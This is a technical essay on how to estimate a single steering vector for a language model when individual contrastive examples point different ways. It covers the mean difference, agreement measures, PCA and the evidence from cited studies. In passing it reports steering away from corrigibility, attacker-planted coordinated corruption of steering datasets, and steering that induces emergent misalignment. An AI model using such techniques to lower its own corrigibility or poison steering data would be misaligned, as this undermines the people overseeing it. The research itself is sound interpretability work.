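# How to estimate a steering direction when individual examples point different ways

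## Steering vectors and the examples they are computed from

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state as it runs to make some behaviour more likely. This doesn't change the model's weights or take up space in the prompt. Researchers have built steering vectors for many behaviours, including refusing requests, telling the truth and sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say). They usually compute a vector from paired texts, often a few hundred pairs, in which one text shows the behaviour and the other does not. Each pair gives a direction in which to push the model. These directions often differ, so researchers have to combine them into one vector or decide that one vector isn't enough.

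### One pair of texts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

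Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, works through a pair of texts about short-sightedness, meaning a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Lightly reworded, one of the two texts runs:

> Would you rather have 10 dollars now, or 100 dollars after waiting a week?
>
> (A) 100 dollars after a week
>
> (B) 10 dollars right now
>
> Answer: (B

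This is the positive text, because B is the short-sighted answer. The negative text is the same except that it ends in "(A", and the two texts form a contrastive pair. Braun runs Llama 2-7B-Chat on each text separately and records the activation at layer 13, at the position of the answer letter. The positive activation minus the negative activation is the pair's activation difference. It should capture how the model's internal state changes when the answer is the short-sighted one.

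It also captures other things, such as the answer letter, since one text ends in B and the other in A. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) found that activations in this format always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. So the difference for the ten-dollar pair has one component for impatience and another for the letter. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) therefore randomises which letter stands for the target behaviour. The letter component then has the opposite sign in half the pairs, and averaging should cancel most of it. Each individual difference still contains it, so the differences disagree somewhat even in a flawless dataset.

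### From many pairs to one vector

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which preceded the standard method, uses a single pair of prompts. It subtracts the activation for a prompt about hate, for example, from the activation for a prompt about love, and adds the result to the model's activations on other text. Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds, reasoning that more pairs would mean less noise. Their procedure, contrastive activation addition, is the standard method. It records both activations for every pair at a chosen layer and averages the differences. When the model responds to a new prompt, the method multiplies that average by a chosen number and adds it to the activations at the same layer. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token position after the prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it at the last token position.

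Write aᵢ for the positive activation of pair i and bᵢ for the negative one. With n pairs, the average is

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ

because a sum of differences equals the difference of the sums. The right-hand side is the mean of the positive class minus the mean of the negative class. That is why the same vector goes by both "mean difference" and "difference of means".

The identity has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the positive activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4) and the negative ones are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Paired in that order, they give differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2), which stand at right angles. Swap the two negatives and the differences become (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which point largely against each other. Both pairings average to (1, 1). The choice of partners thus has no influence on the mean difference and a great deal of influence on how much the examples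 appear to disagree. Braun makes the same observation about directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the activation differences and their mean. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

Some datasets have no pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) computes a vector for backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons its current approach and tries another. The vector is the mean activation over passages that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, minus the mean over the full dataset. This is a valid difference of means, but it is not an average of differences between paired examples, so a method that needs those individual differences cannot be applied until someone constructs pairs.

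### Strength and outcome

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative strength pushes away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards and away from corrigibility, a willingness to let people change or correct it. Over 50 held-out questions, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1. For sycophancy, steering towards the behaviour slightly lowered the average probability, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at strength 1, and steering away lowered it to 0.56 at strength −1.

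Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified transformer and checked the results on eleven language models. They found that as steering strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that the position of the peak depends on the prompt. The strength must be large enough to change the behaviour but not so large that it ruins the output.

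For multiple-choice questions, the usual outcome measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. In the ten-dollar question, it is the logit of B minus the logit of A. The steering effect on one input is the logit difference with steering minus the logit difference without it. If steering raises the difference from −1.5 to 0.5, the steering effect is 2, and the probability of B, counting only the two letters, rises from 0.18 to 0.62. If steering raises the difference from 4 to 6, the effect is also 2, but the probability of B rises only from 0.98 to just under 1. Tan and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities for roughly this reason. Both measures rank answers identically, but the logit difference is taken before the softmax, so it should respond more linearly to a change in the activations.

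Steering effects vary from input to input, and on some inputs, the reversed inputs, the effect is negative.

### What the average is an estimate of

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from statistics to the study of model internals. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. For a pollster, the share of all voters who back a candidate is an estimand, and calculating the share in a sample of a thousand is an estimator. Joshi and colleagues criticise interpretability research for often leaving the estimand implicit.

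The mean difference could be an estimate of several quantities. One is the average activation difference over all the pairs that might have been collected. Another is the direction that the valid examples share. A practitioner probably cares most about a third, the direction that best raises the logit difference on the inputs the model will receive in use. This third quantity concerns the effect of an intervention, and Joshi and colleagues warn that patterns in recorded activations do not by themselves establish such effects.

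The most effective direction may not be unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, infinitely many vectors change a model's output in the same way, because some components of any vector have no effect on the later layers. Two estimators can therefore return different vectors that steer equally well. Researchers comparing estimators need to state whether they are scoring the vectors or their effects.

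### A toy dataset

In an invented example, ten contrastive pairs are all meant to show the same behaviour, and each of the model's activations is only two numbers. The activation difference is (2, 0) for seven of the pairs and (−1, 2) for the other three. The angle between these two directions is about 117 degrees.

We assume for now that steering along a vector v of length 1 affects each group by the inner product of v with that group's difference, which is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Steering along (1, 0) then has an effect of 2 on the seven and −1 on the three, so the three are reversed inputs. Steering along (0, 1) has no effect on the seven and an effect of 2 on the three. Steering along (0.6, 0.8), which lies between these directions, has effects of 1.2 and 1.0. Every direction between about 27 and 90 degrees from the first axis helps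 both groups, and larger angles in this range help the three more and the seven less.

The assumption rests partly on calculus and partly on a guess. For small strengths, the change in any logit is approximately linear in the added vector, and Venkatesh and Kurapath put the error at the order of the strength squared. The steering effect on an input is therefore roughly the strength times the inner product of v with the gradient of the logit difference, a vector that records how sensitive that difference is to each number in the activation. The guess is that the pair's own activation difference can stand in for this gradient, as it does in the toy model, although the two vectors may differ.

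The evidence for the substitution is indirect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used three models to test a range of directions, from one built to detect a concept to the mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, in every model, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the direction that detected best was. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, though that advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detecting and for steering matched. These results are average effects over a dataset, so they give little evidence about whether each group responds according to its own difference, which the toy requires.

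Two other theoretical models differ from the toy model in how the effect of steering varies between inputs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space. It derives that steering shifts the log-odds of the concept in proportion to strength, by an amount that does not depend on the input. If that held exactly, there would be no reversed inputs. The toy model keeps the proportionality but lets the slope differ between groups. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) is closer to the toy model, since one factor in its steering effect is proportional to the projection of a sample's own difference onto the steering direction. But it multiplies that factor by a second one, absent from the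 toy model, which grows as the steering vector departs from the sample's difference. As a result, a perfectly aligned vector is not the best one.

### Are the three bad data, noise or a real group?

Suppose the target behaviour is again short-sightedness. The three odd pairs may ask about money just as the other seven do, and their differences may have come out at (−1, 2) through accidents of wording, names and answer letters. In that case the variation is noise: all ten pairs have the same underlying direction, and each pair's difference is that direction plus an error. Venkatesh and Kurapath's setup includes this kind of noise, since it treats an activation as a function of the prompt and the trait, plus random error. Three exactly equal errors would be an unlikely coincidence, so the toy example's points are better read as the centres of two loose clouds, which with only ten examples could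 easily be one wide scatter.

Alternatively, the three pairs may not show short-sightedness at all, which would make them contamination. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish random corruption, mislabelling and coordinated corruption. Random corruption is junk with no describable pattern, such as the output of a faulty text generator. In mislabelled pairs, the positive and negative texts are swapped. Coordinated corruption consists of pairs that all represent some other behaviour, whether an attacker planted them or a file got mixed up. Swapping the texts reverses the sign of an activation difference, so a mislabelled copy of one of the seven would sit at (−2, 0), whereas the three are at (−1, 2). If they are contamination, coordinated corruption fits better than mislabelling. They could be, for example, three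 pairs about recklessness that ended up in the wrong dataset.

The remaining possibility is that the three examples are valid but belong to a different subpopulation. For instance, the seven might be about money and the three about health, and the model might represent impatience differently in the two settings. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a single mean difference assumes a concept is represented the same way everywhere in activation space, whereas real activations often cluster by context. *Curveball Steering* (2026) gives an example for corrigibility. Its nonlinear method computes a separate displacement for each example, and the distribution of cosine similarities between these displacements and the mean difference has several distinct peaks.

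An example that points away from the majority may or may not be a bad one. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compared the average directions that five pairs of instructions produced over 100 questions, and found that some pairs differed systematically from the rest. Leaving those pairs out gave the better vector in 67% of one set of matched comparisons. But which pairs differed, and whether dropping them helped or hurt, depended on the model. Tan and colleagues were similarly unsure why some behaviours could not be steered. The datasets might have been too small or too poor, or the model might represent what was assumed to be one behaviour as several.

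The right estimator depends on whether the three are noise, contamination or a real group. If they are noise, they still carry information about the common direction, so the estimator should use them. If they are contamination, it should ignore them. If they are a real group, ignoring them may produce a vector that has the opposite of the intended effect on every similar input later, and the sensible target could be a compromise direction or two separate vectors. The ten differences are the same in all three cases, so an estimator that uses only those differences has to rely on an assumption about which case holds.

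## How much individual examples disagree, and what that predicts

Measuring how much the differences disagree helps predict whether a steering vector will work, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from noise, contamination or a real subpopulation.

### Four measures

Here δᵢ is the activation difference of pair i, and s is the mean of all n differences. The pairwise cosine is the cosine similarity between two pairs' differences. In the toy dataset, it is 1 for two pairs from the same group, −0.45 for two pairs from different groups, and 0.32 on average over all 45 combinations.

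Directional agreement instead averages the cosine between each difference and s. The toy mean is (1.1, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.88 with the seven and 0.04 with the three, so directional agreement is 0.63. This average doesn't show that seven examples lie close to the vector and three are almost at right angles to it, so Braun also plots the whole distribution of cosines.

The norm ratio is the average length (norm) of the differences divided by the length of s. In the toy example it is 2.07 / 1.25, or about 1.65. By Jensen's inequality, the ratio is always at least 1. Components that point in opposite directions cancel in the average, which shortens s but not the individual differences. If all the differences have the same length, directional agreement is exactly 1 divided by the norm ratio. When lengths vary little, the two measures are nearly interchangeable. In the toy example, 1/1.65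 is 0.61 and directional agreement is 0.63.

The discriminability index, d′, uses the activations themselves. It projects every activation onto the line through the positive mean and the negative mean, which turns each one into a single number, and then compares the gap between the classes with their spread:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

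If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a random positive activation lies further along the line than a random negative one 76% of the time at d′ = 1 and 99.8% at d′ = 4. The toy example specifies only differences, so it has no d′.

Unlike agreement, d′ doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. In the earlier example with four activations, swapping the partners lowers directional agreement from 0.71 to 0.32 but doesn't change d′. The two measures also treat shared variation differently, as *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) shows for a score closely related to d′. Variation that both texts in a pair share, such as their topic, spreads out both classes but cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. A dataset with very varied topics could therefore have a low d′ and high agreement.

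### Which behaviours can be steered

Braun computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours, each with its own dataset of multiple-choice questions. Each vector was computed from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested on 500 other questions from the same dataset. Higher directional agreement was correlated with a larger average steering effect, fewer reversed inputs and higher steerability, which is the slope of the average logit difference as steering strength increases from −1.5 to 1.5. All three correlations were statistically significant.

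The index d′ predicted the same three outcomes and correlated with agreement. Along the line between their means, the positive and negative activations formed separate clusters in the most steerable datasets and overlapping clusters in the least steerable ones.

Norm ratios were near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. The differences within each dataset had similar lengths, so these ratios imply directional agreement of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference points about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

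Part of this relationship follows almost automatically from the vector's length. Standard steering doesn't rescale the mean difference, so when the differences cancel, the vector gets shorter and a strength of 1 gives a weaker push. A dataset with low agreement would show a smaller average effect even if its direction were perfect. But a shorter vector can't explain the reversed inputs, because to a first approximation, shortening it shrinks every steering effect without changing the sign. The link between agreement and reversed inputs is therefore better evidence that direction matters.

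*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found a similar pattern in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. Directional agreement correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model. Steerability correlated about as strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82, with a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance of the two classes.

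They also tested the numerator of that ratio, squared length, on its own. On the personality datasets, it correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the four Qwen and Gemma models, but at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. The full ratio was the better predictor in every model except the smaller Qwen. Length seems to account for a good part of the relationship in some models, but not for all of it.

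*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the mean activation difference and steering quality across 50 behaviours. This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because the paper tested size rather than agreement between examples, and it measured how strongly the model's output expressed a trait. But Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, measured success on multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether agreement predicts steering equally well when a model writes freely.

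### Which layer to steer

The evidence on how to choose layers for a single behaviour is more mixed. LayerNavigator, a 2025 method, favours layers where the differences agree and the classes separate. TopoSteer, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, does nearly the opposite and picks the layers where the differences are most spread out. It measures spread as the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines connecting all the differences.

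The comparison of TopoSteer with LayerNavigator covered six personality traits and five models, with one, two or three steered layers. Taking the better of TopoSteer's two variants each time, it beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. The largest gains were on Qwen2.5-3B and came from the variant that first rescales every difference to length 1, so that only disagreement in direction counts. Steering at the single layer this variant chose gave the intended answer an average probability of 72%, compared with 64% at LayerNavigator's choice of layer and 64% without steering.

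Bhattarai and Alhanai nevertheless found that agreement still correlated with steerability at 0.65 after they controlled for the dataset, so the remaining variation was mainly between layers. Both results could hold if agreement distinguishes layers where steering works from layers where it does nothing, but doesn't show which of the working layers is best. In that case, agreement may be reasonable for excluding layers but poor for choosing among the rest.

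### Why more data does not cure disagreement

Suppose each activation difference is a true mean μ plus an independent error that averages zero:

δᵢ = μ + eᵢ

Let the error have r times the length of μ, in the sense that its average squared length is r²‖μ‖². Averaging n differences leaves μ unchanged and divides the average squared length of the error by n. If the error is spread over many of the 4,096 dimensions, it is almost at right angles to μ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the estimated mean is then about ‖μ‖²(1 + r²/n), and its cosine with the true mean is

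cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + r²/n)

A single difference (n = 1) is about √(1 + r²) times as long as the true mean, so the ratio of their lengths gives an estimate of r. A ratio of 2 means r² is about 3, and a ratio of 4 means r² is about 15.

| Number of pairs | Cosine with the true mean, norm ratio 2 | Cosine with the true mean, norm ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
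| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At a norm ratio of 4, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the mean difference with a cosine of 0.93 to the true mean. More pairs would improve this estimate, but the individual differences would still have a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true mean. If an input's steering effect depends on its own difference, as the toy model assumes, steering with even the exact mean would have the reverse effect on some inputs.

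The measured convergence curves fit this account fairly well. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. Most datasets had a cosine above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. These cosines are slightly inflated because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs. Allowing for this overlap, the formula predicts 0.95 at 100 pairs and 0.97 at 150 for a norm ratio of 4. A dataset would need a ratio of about 5.5 to fall below 0.9 at 100 pairs.

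Braun also found that vectors for the more steerable datasets converge faster. This follows from the formula if those datasets have a smaller r, so it is another effect of how much the examples disagree and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The formula is less reliable when the errors lie mostly along one axis, as errors from the answer letter do. If the target answer is B in seven of ten sampled pairs and A in the other three, the average keeps 40% of the letter component. With an even split, it keeps none. Vectors from small random samples can therefore vary more than the formula suggests. Balancing the letters within each sample, not just in the full dataset, removes this part of the error.

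Small samples also inflate agreement, because each difference is included in the mean it is compared with. Noise with no common direction gives a directional agreement of about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.06 for 250. An agreement of 0.3 is therefore about what noise alone would give with ten pairs, but with 250 it is clear evidence of a non-zero mean.

### The same behaviour in seven prompt formats

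Braun also varied the training prompts, using seven formats with different combinations of an answer at the end (a letter, or Yes or No), an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The lowest were between formats with an answer at the end and formats without one. Braun suggests that this is because the model is about to produce the answer when the prompt lacks one, and the text after the answer when the prompt includes one, which probably requires different internal representations.

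Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same experiments, reports cosines above 0.99 between vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 pairs in one format. Each format has its own mean, so changing the format changes the estimand, and collecting more pairs would only estimate each mean more precisely.

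Instructions raised agreement sharply. When the pairs had an instruction and no answer at the end, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all the pairs. Every pair in a dataset contains the same two instructions, so the same change of wording contributes to every difference. Yet no format steered clearly better than the others, even though agreement was much higher in the formats with instructions. The test questions never contained instructions, which may have put those formats at a disadvantage. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours within one format than for comparing formats.

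The formats mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 between many of them. Braun concludes that unreliability comes from how the model represents a behaviour and that better training prompts can't remove it. But across individual questions, the correlations between formats were much more mixed, and some were negative. So the behaviour largely determines how well steering works on average, but the format considerably affects which inputs it works for.

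### Does disagreement mean that the concept is not linear?

Braun suggests that low agreement is a sign of a non-linear representation, one that no single direction can approximate well. This is possible, but other things can cause low agreement on their own.

Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which the concept is a single direction. Each activation is that direction times a coefficient, plus 20 to 120 background features, and the coefficient is larger on average in the positive class. Directional agreement still varied across settings, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction. A perfectly linear concept can therefore produce low agreement if the background is strong enough.

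They take this as evidence that steering works to the extent that the vector recovers the true direction. I think this only partly explains Braun's results. The artificial data has 400 pairs per setting, and the expected difference lies exactly along the true direction, so the mean can miss it only through sampling error. In Braun's data, the formula gives a cosine of 0.97 at 250 pairs even for a norm ratio of 4, so sampling error is too small to explain why steering fails. Either the mean points the wrong way, for example because something else changes along with the behaviour in most pairs, or the inputs respond differently to the same vector.

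Prompt format alone can also make examples disagree, as the answer letters do. Nguyen and colleagues studied the same effect in personality datasets with balanced Yes/No answers, where each difference is a behaviour component b plus or minus an answer component t. On Llama-3-8B, the 700 differences for each trait split into two groups of 350, with the same members at all 32 layers.

The effect on agreement can be large. If t is four times as long as b and at right angles to it, directional agreement is 0.24 and the norm ratio is 4.1. By Braun's figures, these values would suggest that the behaviour is very hard to steer, even though b is identical in every pair.

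The same example shows a gap in Braun's argument about norms, because a difference's length does not indicate its direction. In all 36 datasets, the lengths of the differences form roughly a single peak, and Braun concludes that complex distributions with several peaks do not cause unreliable steering. But when b and t are at right angles, b + t and b − t have the same length, so two groups that point in very different directions share one peak. The toy's groups have lengths of 2 and 2.24, and a little scatter would merge those too. The single peaks do support Braun's narrower claim that inconsistent magnitude is not the main problem.

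Pairwise cosines can distinguish cases that have the same directional agreement. In a space with many dimensions, examples made of one common direction plus noise 1.25 times as long would have a directional agreement of about 0.63, the same as the toy example. Their pairwise cosines would be close to 0.4, whereas the toy example's are either 1 or −0.45. Two clusters of pairwise cosines would still not show that the model represents the behaviour in two ways, since a mixture of Yes and No answers alone can produce them.

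## The mean difference and what it estimates

Two mathematical arguments support the mean difference as the best steering vector. Both are correct, but a vector can be "best" by either argument's definition and still fail on a large group of inputs.

### The smallest average error

Take any vector v and measure its squared distance from each activation difference δᵢ. The mean difference s makes the average of these squared distances as small as possible, because

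average of ‖δᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖δᵢ − s‖² + ‖s − v‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v equals s. The first term is therefore the error that remains even with the best single vector.

Adding s to every negative activation also moves their mean exactly onto the mean of the positive class. The shift doesn't change how the negative activations are spread around their mean, so an individual activation may still end up far from its positive partner.

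In the toy dataset, s is (1.1, 0.6). Without steering, the average squared distance from a negative activation to its partner is 4.3, and adding s lowers it to 2.73. All of the improvement comes from the seven similar pairs, whose squared distance falls from 4 to 1.17. For the other three pairs, it rises from 5 to 6.37, so by this measure the best single vector is worse for them than no steering.

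Real datasets leave a larger error. If the differences have similar lengths and the norm ratio is R, about 1 − 1/R² of the squared distance remains. At a ratio of 2, which is typical of Braun's most steerable datasets, 75% remains, and at a ratio of 4, 94% remains.

### Im and Li's argument

Im and Li (2025) base their argument for the mean on this property in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They assume that steering adds one constant vector to the activations, that the goal is to turn each negative activation into the positive activation of the same pair, and that squared distance measures the remaining error. Under these assumptions, the mean difference is optimal for any distribution of pairs whose class means are finite.

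Im and Li start with an idealised case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v\*. The mean difference then recovers v\* exactly, in both direction and length, even from a single pair. They contrast this with a linear classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones, whose weights can also serve as a steering vector. If training starts from zero weights, the first step is exactly along the mean difference. Later steps can turn the weight vector away from that direction, and its length need not match that of v\*.

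In practice, the two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the mean difference with the direction from a logistic regression classifier for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between them was 0.94 to 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

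When the differences vary, the theorem still holds, but v\* no longer exists. "Optimal" then means only that no other constant vector has a smaller average error. Im and Li acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the best result for each example.

The case for the mean also depends heavily on measuring error by squared distance, which gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, including directions that have no effect on later layers. A vector could have a larger squared error than the mean and still change the answer more, so experiments are needed to determine whether the mean steers well.

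### Im and Li's experiments

Im and Li steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 on seven behaviours, comparing the mean difference with a classifier and two methods based on principal components. They used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each method. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, that probability was 86%, compared with 79% for the classifier and 64% for each of the principal-component methods. The mean difference was also the most effective at steering away from each of the seven behaviours.

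The results were more mixed when the model wrote free answers and GPT-4 scored them. The mean difference had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. For corrigibility, GPT-4's scores for steering towards and away from the behaviour differed by 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the mean difference.

Im and Li also looked at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. For every behaviour, the mean difference lowered that answer's average probability on these questions, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it slightly. The mean difference's good overall score therefore came from large gains on questions where the model didn't initially prefer the target answer.

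Their explanation is that the objective only considers negative activations as starting points. I think overshooting is likely part of the reason. Adding s to an activation at the positive mean moves it twice as far from the negative mean as the positive mean is, and a multiplier of 3 moves it further. The theorem does not cover this case.

### The worst-case argument

In a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, an AI research group, Belrose gives an argument that doesn't rely on squared distance. It starts from the worry that the labels may not match the concept the model uses. For example, labels for truthfulness might reflect common human misconceptions.

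Suppose the model's own concept is a linear score β·x + α, where x is an activation and the weights β are unknown. The argument assumes that this score predicts the labels better than any constant guess, under a loss function that is convex and penalises scores for moving towards the wrong label. Most standard classification losses qualify. It then has three steps:

1. The inner product of β and s must be positive. If it weren't, the average score of the positive class would be no higher than that of the negative class. Replacing every score with its class average can't increase a convex loss, and moving both averages to one common value can't increase it either. But that common value is a constant guess, so the score would be no better than a constant guess.
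2. Conversely, any β whose inner product with s is positive could be the true one, after suitable rescaling. The labels therefore rule out half of all directions and nothing more.
3. If the steering direction has any component at right angles to s, some permissible β has a large opposing component there, and steering lowers the score. Only the direction of s raises the score for every permissible β.

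This guarantees the sign of the effect but gives no useful lower bound on its size. The effect would be close to zero if the true β were very short or almost at right angles to s.

The argument also assumes one set of weights for all inputs. In the toy example, the effect on the seven depends on the weights (2, 0) and the effect on the three depends on (−1, 2). Their inner products with the mean are 2.2 and 0.1, so steering along s helps both groups, the second only slightly. If the second product were negative, steering would hurt the three, and the theorem would not rule this out. It assumes weights that predict the labels of the whole dataset better than a constant guess, and the weights for the three would not.

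The class means are farthest apart along the mean difference. *Selective Steering* (2026) claims that this direction maximally separates the two classes, but how much they overlap also depends on the spread of the activations.

### Principal components of the differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) is another way to get one direction from many differences. It subtracts the mean difference from each of them and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most, called the first principal component. The subtraction removes what the examples have in common, so the component describes how they differ from one another.

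Subtracting the mean difference before finding the first principal component can go badly wrong with answer letters. Suppose the differences are again b + t and b − t in equal numbers, with the answer component t at right angles to the behaviour b. The mean is b, and subtracting it leaves t and −t. The first principal component therefore points along t and contains none of the behaviour.

In the toy example, the remainders are (0.9, −0.6) for the seven examples and (−2.1, 1.4) for the other three. They all lie on one line, so their first principal component is (0.83, −0.55), the direction from the group of three to the group of seven. Steering along it has an effect of 1.66 on the seven and −1.94 on the three.

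The component's sign is arbitrary, because (−0.83, 0.55) captures the same variance. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips the component if positive activations have a lower average projection onto it than negative ones. This is equivalent to checking the sign of its inner product with the mean difference, so the mean difference determines which way the component points. In the answer-letter example that product is zero, and in real data a slight imbalance between letters would decide the sign.

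PCA finds the right direction when the examples differ mainly in how strongly they show the behaviour. If each difference is the same vector times a different positive number, the variation lies along that vector.

Some methods skip the subtraction and use the top singular vector, the direction with the largest sum of squared projections. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) does this to combine directions from several benchmarks, on the grounds that opposing directions could cancel in an average. For example, if someone swapped the positive and negative texts in half the pairs, the average would be zero, but the top singular vector would still lie along the right axis.

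However, squaring makes an effect of −2 count as much as an effect of 2. The top singular vector of the toy's differences, (0.96, −0.28), has an effect of 1.92 on the seven and −1.52 on the three. *Abstention is not Refusal* treats its singular vector only as a candidate, and checks it by comparing it with each benchmark's direction and by steering both ways. The comparison would reveal the problem in the toy.

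### How the two compare in practice

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, compared the mean with singular-vector constructions at equal length. Their differences come from running a fine-tuned and an original version of Qwen3.5-27B on the same prompts. They steered the original model and counted coherent responses that showed the unwanted behaviour learned in fine-tuning. At the same layers and strength, the results on 313 test prompts were:

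| Construction | Responses showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Top component only | 0 |
| Top 2 components | 12 |
| Top 5 components | 27 |
| Top 10 components | 42 |
| Top 15 components | 41 |
| Mean difference | 105 |

The count for the mean is 34% of the prompts. Elsewhere, Cao and colleagues report 23% for what appears to be the same set-up, but both figures are well above the 13% for ten components. The zero for the top component may mean that the vector had no effect or that it made the output incoherent, because the count excludes incoherent text.

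Im and Li's results also favour the mean difference, but their comparison didn't control for length. They scaled both PCA vectors to length 1, left the mean difference at its natural length, and used the same range of multipliers for each. One PCA method used the differences and the other used the activations themselves, yet when steering towards the behaviour, their average probabilities were within half a point of each other on all seven behaviours, possibly because both vectors were too short to have much effect. Im and Li's plot for corrigibility is better evidence about direction, since the positive and negative activations separate along the mean difference but not along either principal component.

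The main evidence favouring the first principal component of the differences over their mean comes from *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026). They steered models to mention particular things, adopt a style, refuse or talk nonsense, tuning the layers and strength for each method. They counted a response as a success if it was both on target and readable. On Gemma-2-9B, they tested six ways of collecting activations, and the first principal component beat the mean in three, tied in one and lost in two. With activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the mean.

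Across three models, PCA beat the mean difference by 7 to 17 percentage points with ordinary negative examples. The lead shrank to between 0 and 5 points when Ye and colleagues instead subtracted the activation for the same final question without the material that requested the behaviour. One possible explanation is that ordinary pairs differ in some consistent but irrelevant way, such as their wording. PCA removes this difference along with everything else the pairs share, but the mean keeps it. Each score is the best from a grid of settings, so the scores could be lower at a setting fixed in advance.

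I don't think these results justify a general ranking, but they fit the view that PCA can work well when examples vary mostly in the strength of the behaviour and fails when they vary mostly in something else.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's results suggest that the choice between the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations hardly matters. They compared the two methods for five traits in two models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference in measured effect was small in every case. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed largely against each other and still gave similar scores. These similar scores are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem, because two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar scores.

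### What the mean does to the toy groups

Steering along (1.1, 0.6) has an effect per unit length of 1.76 on the seven examples and 0.08 on the other three. How good this result is depends on what those three examples are.

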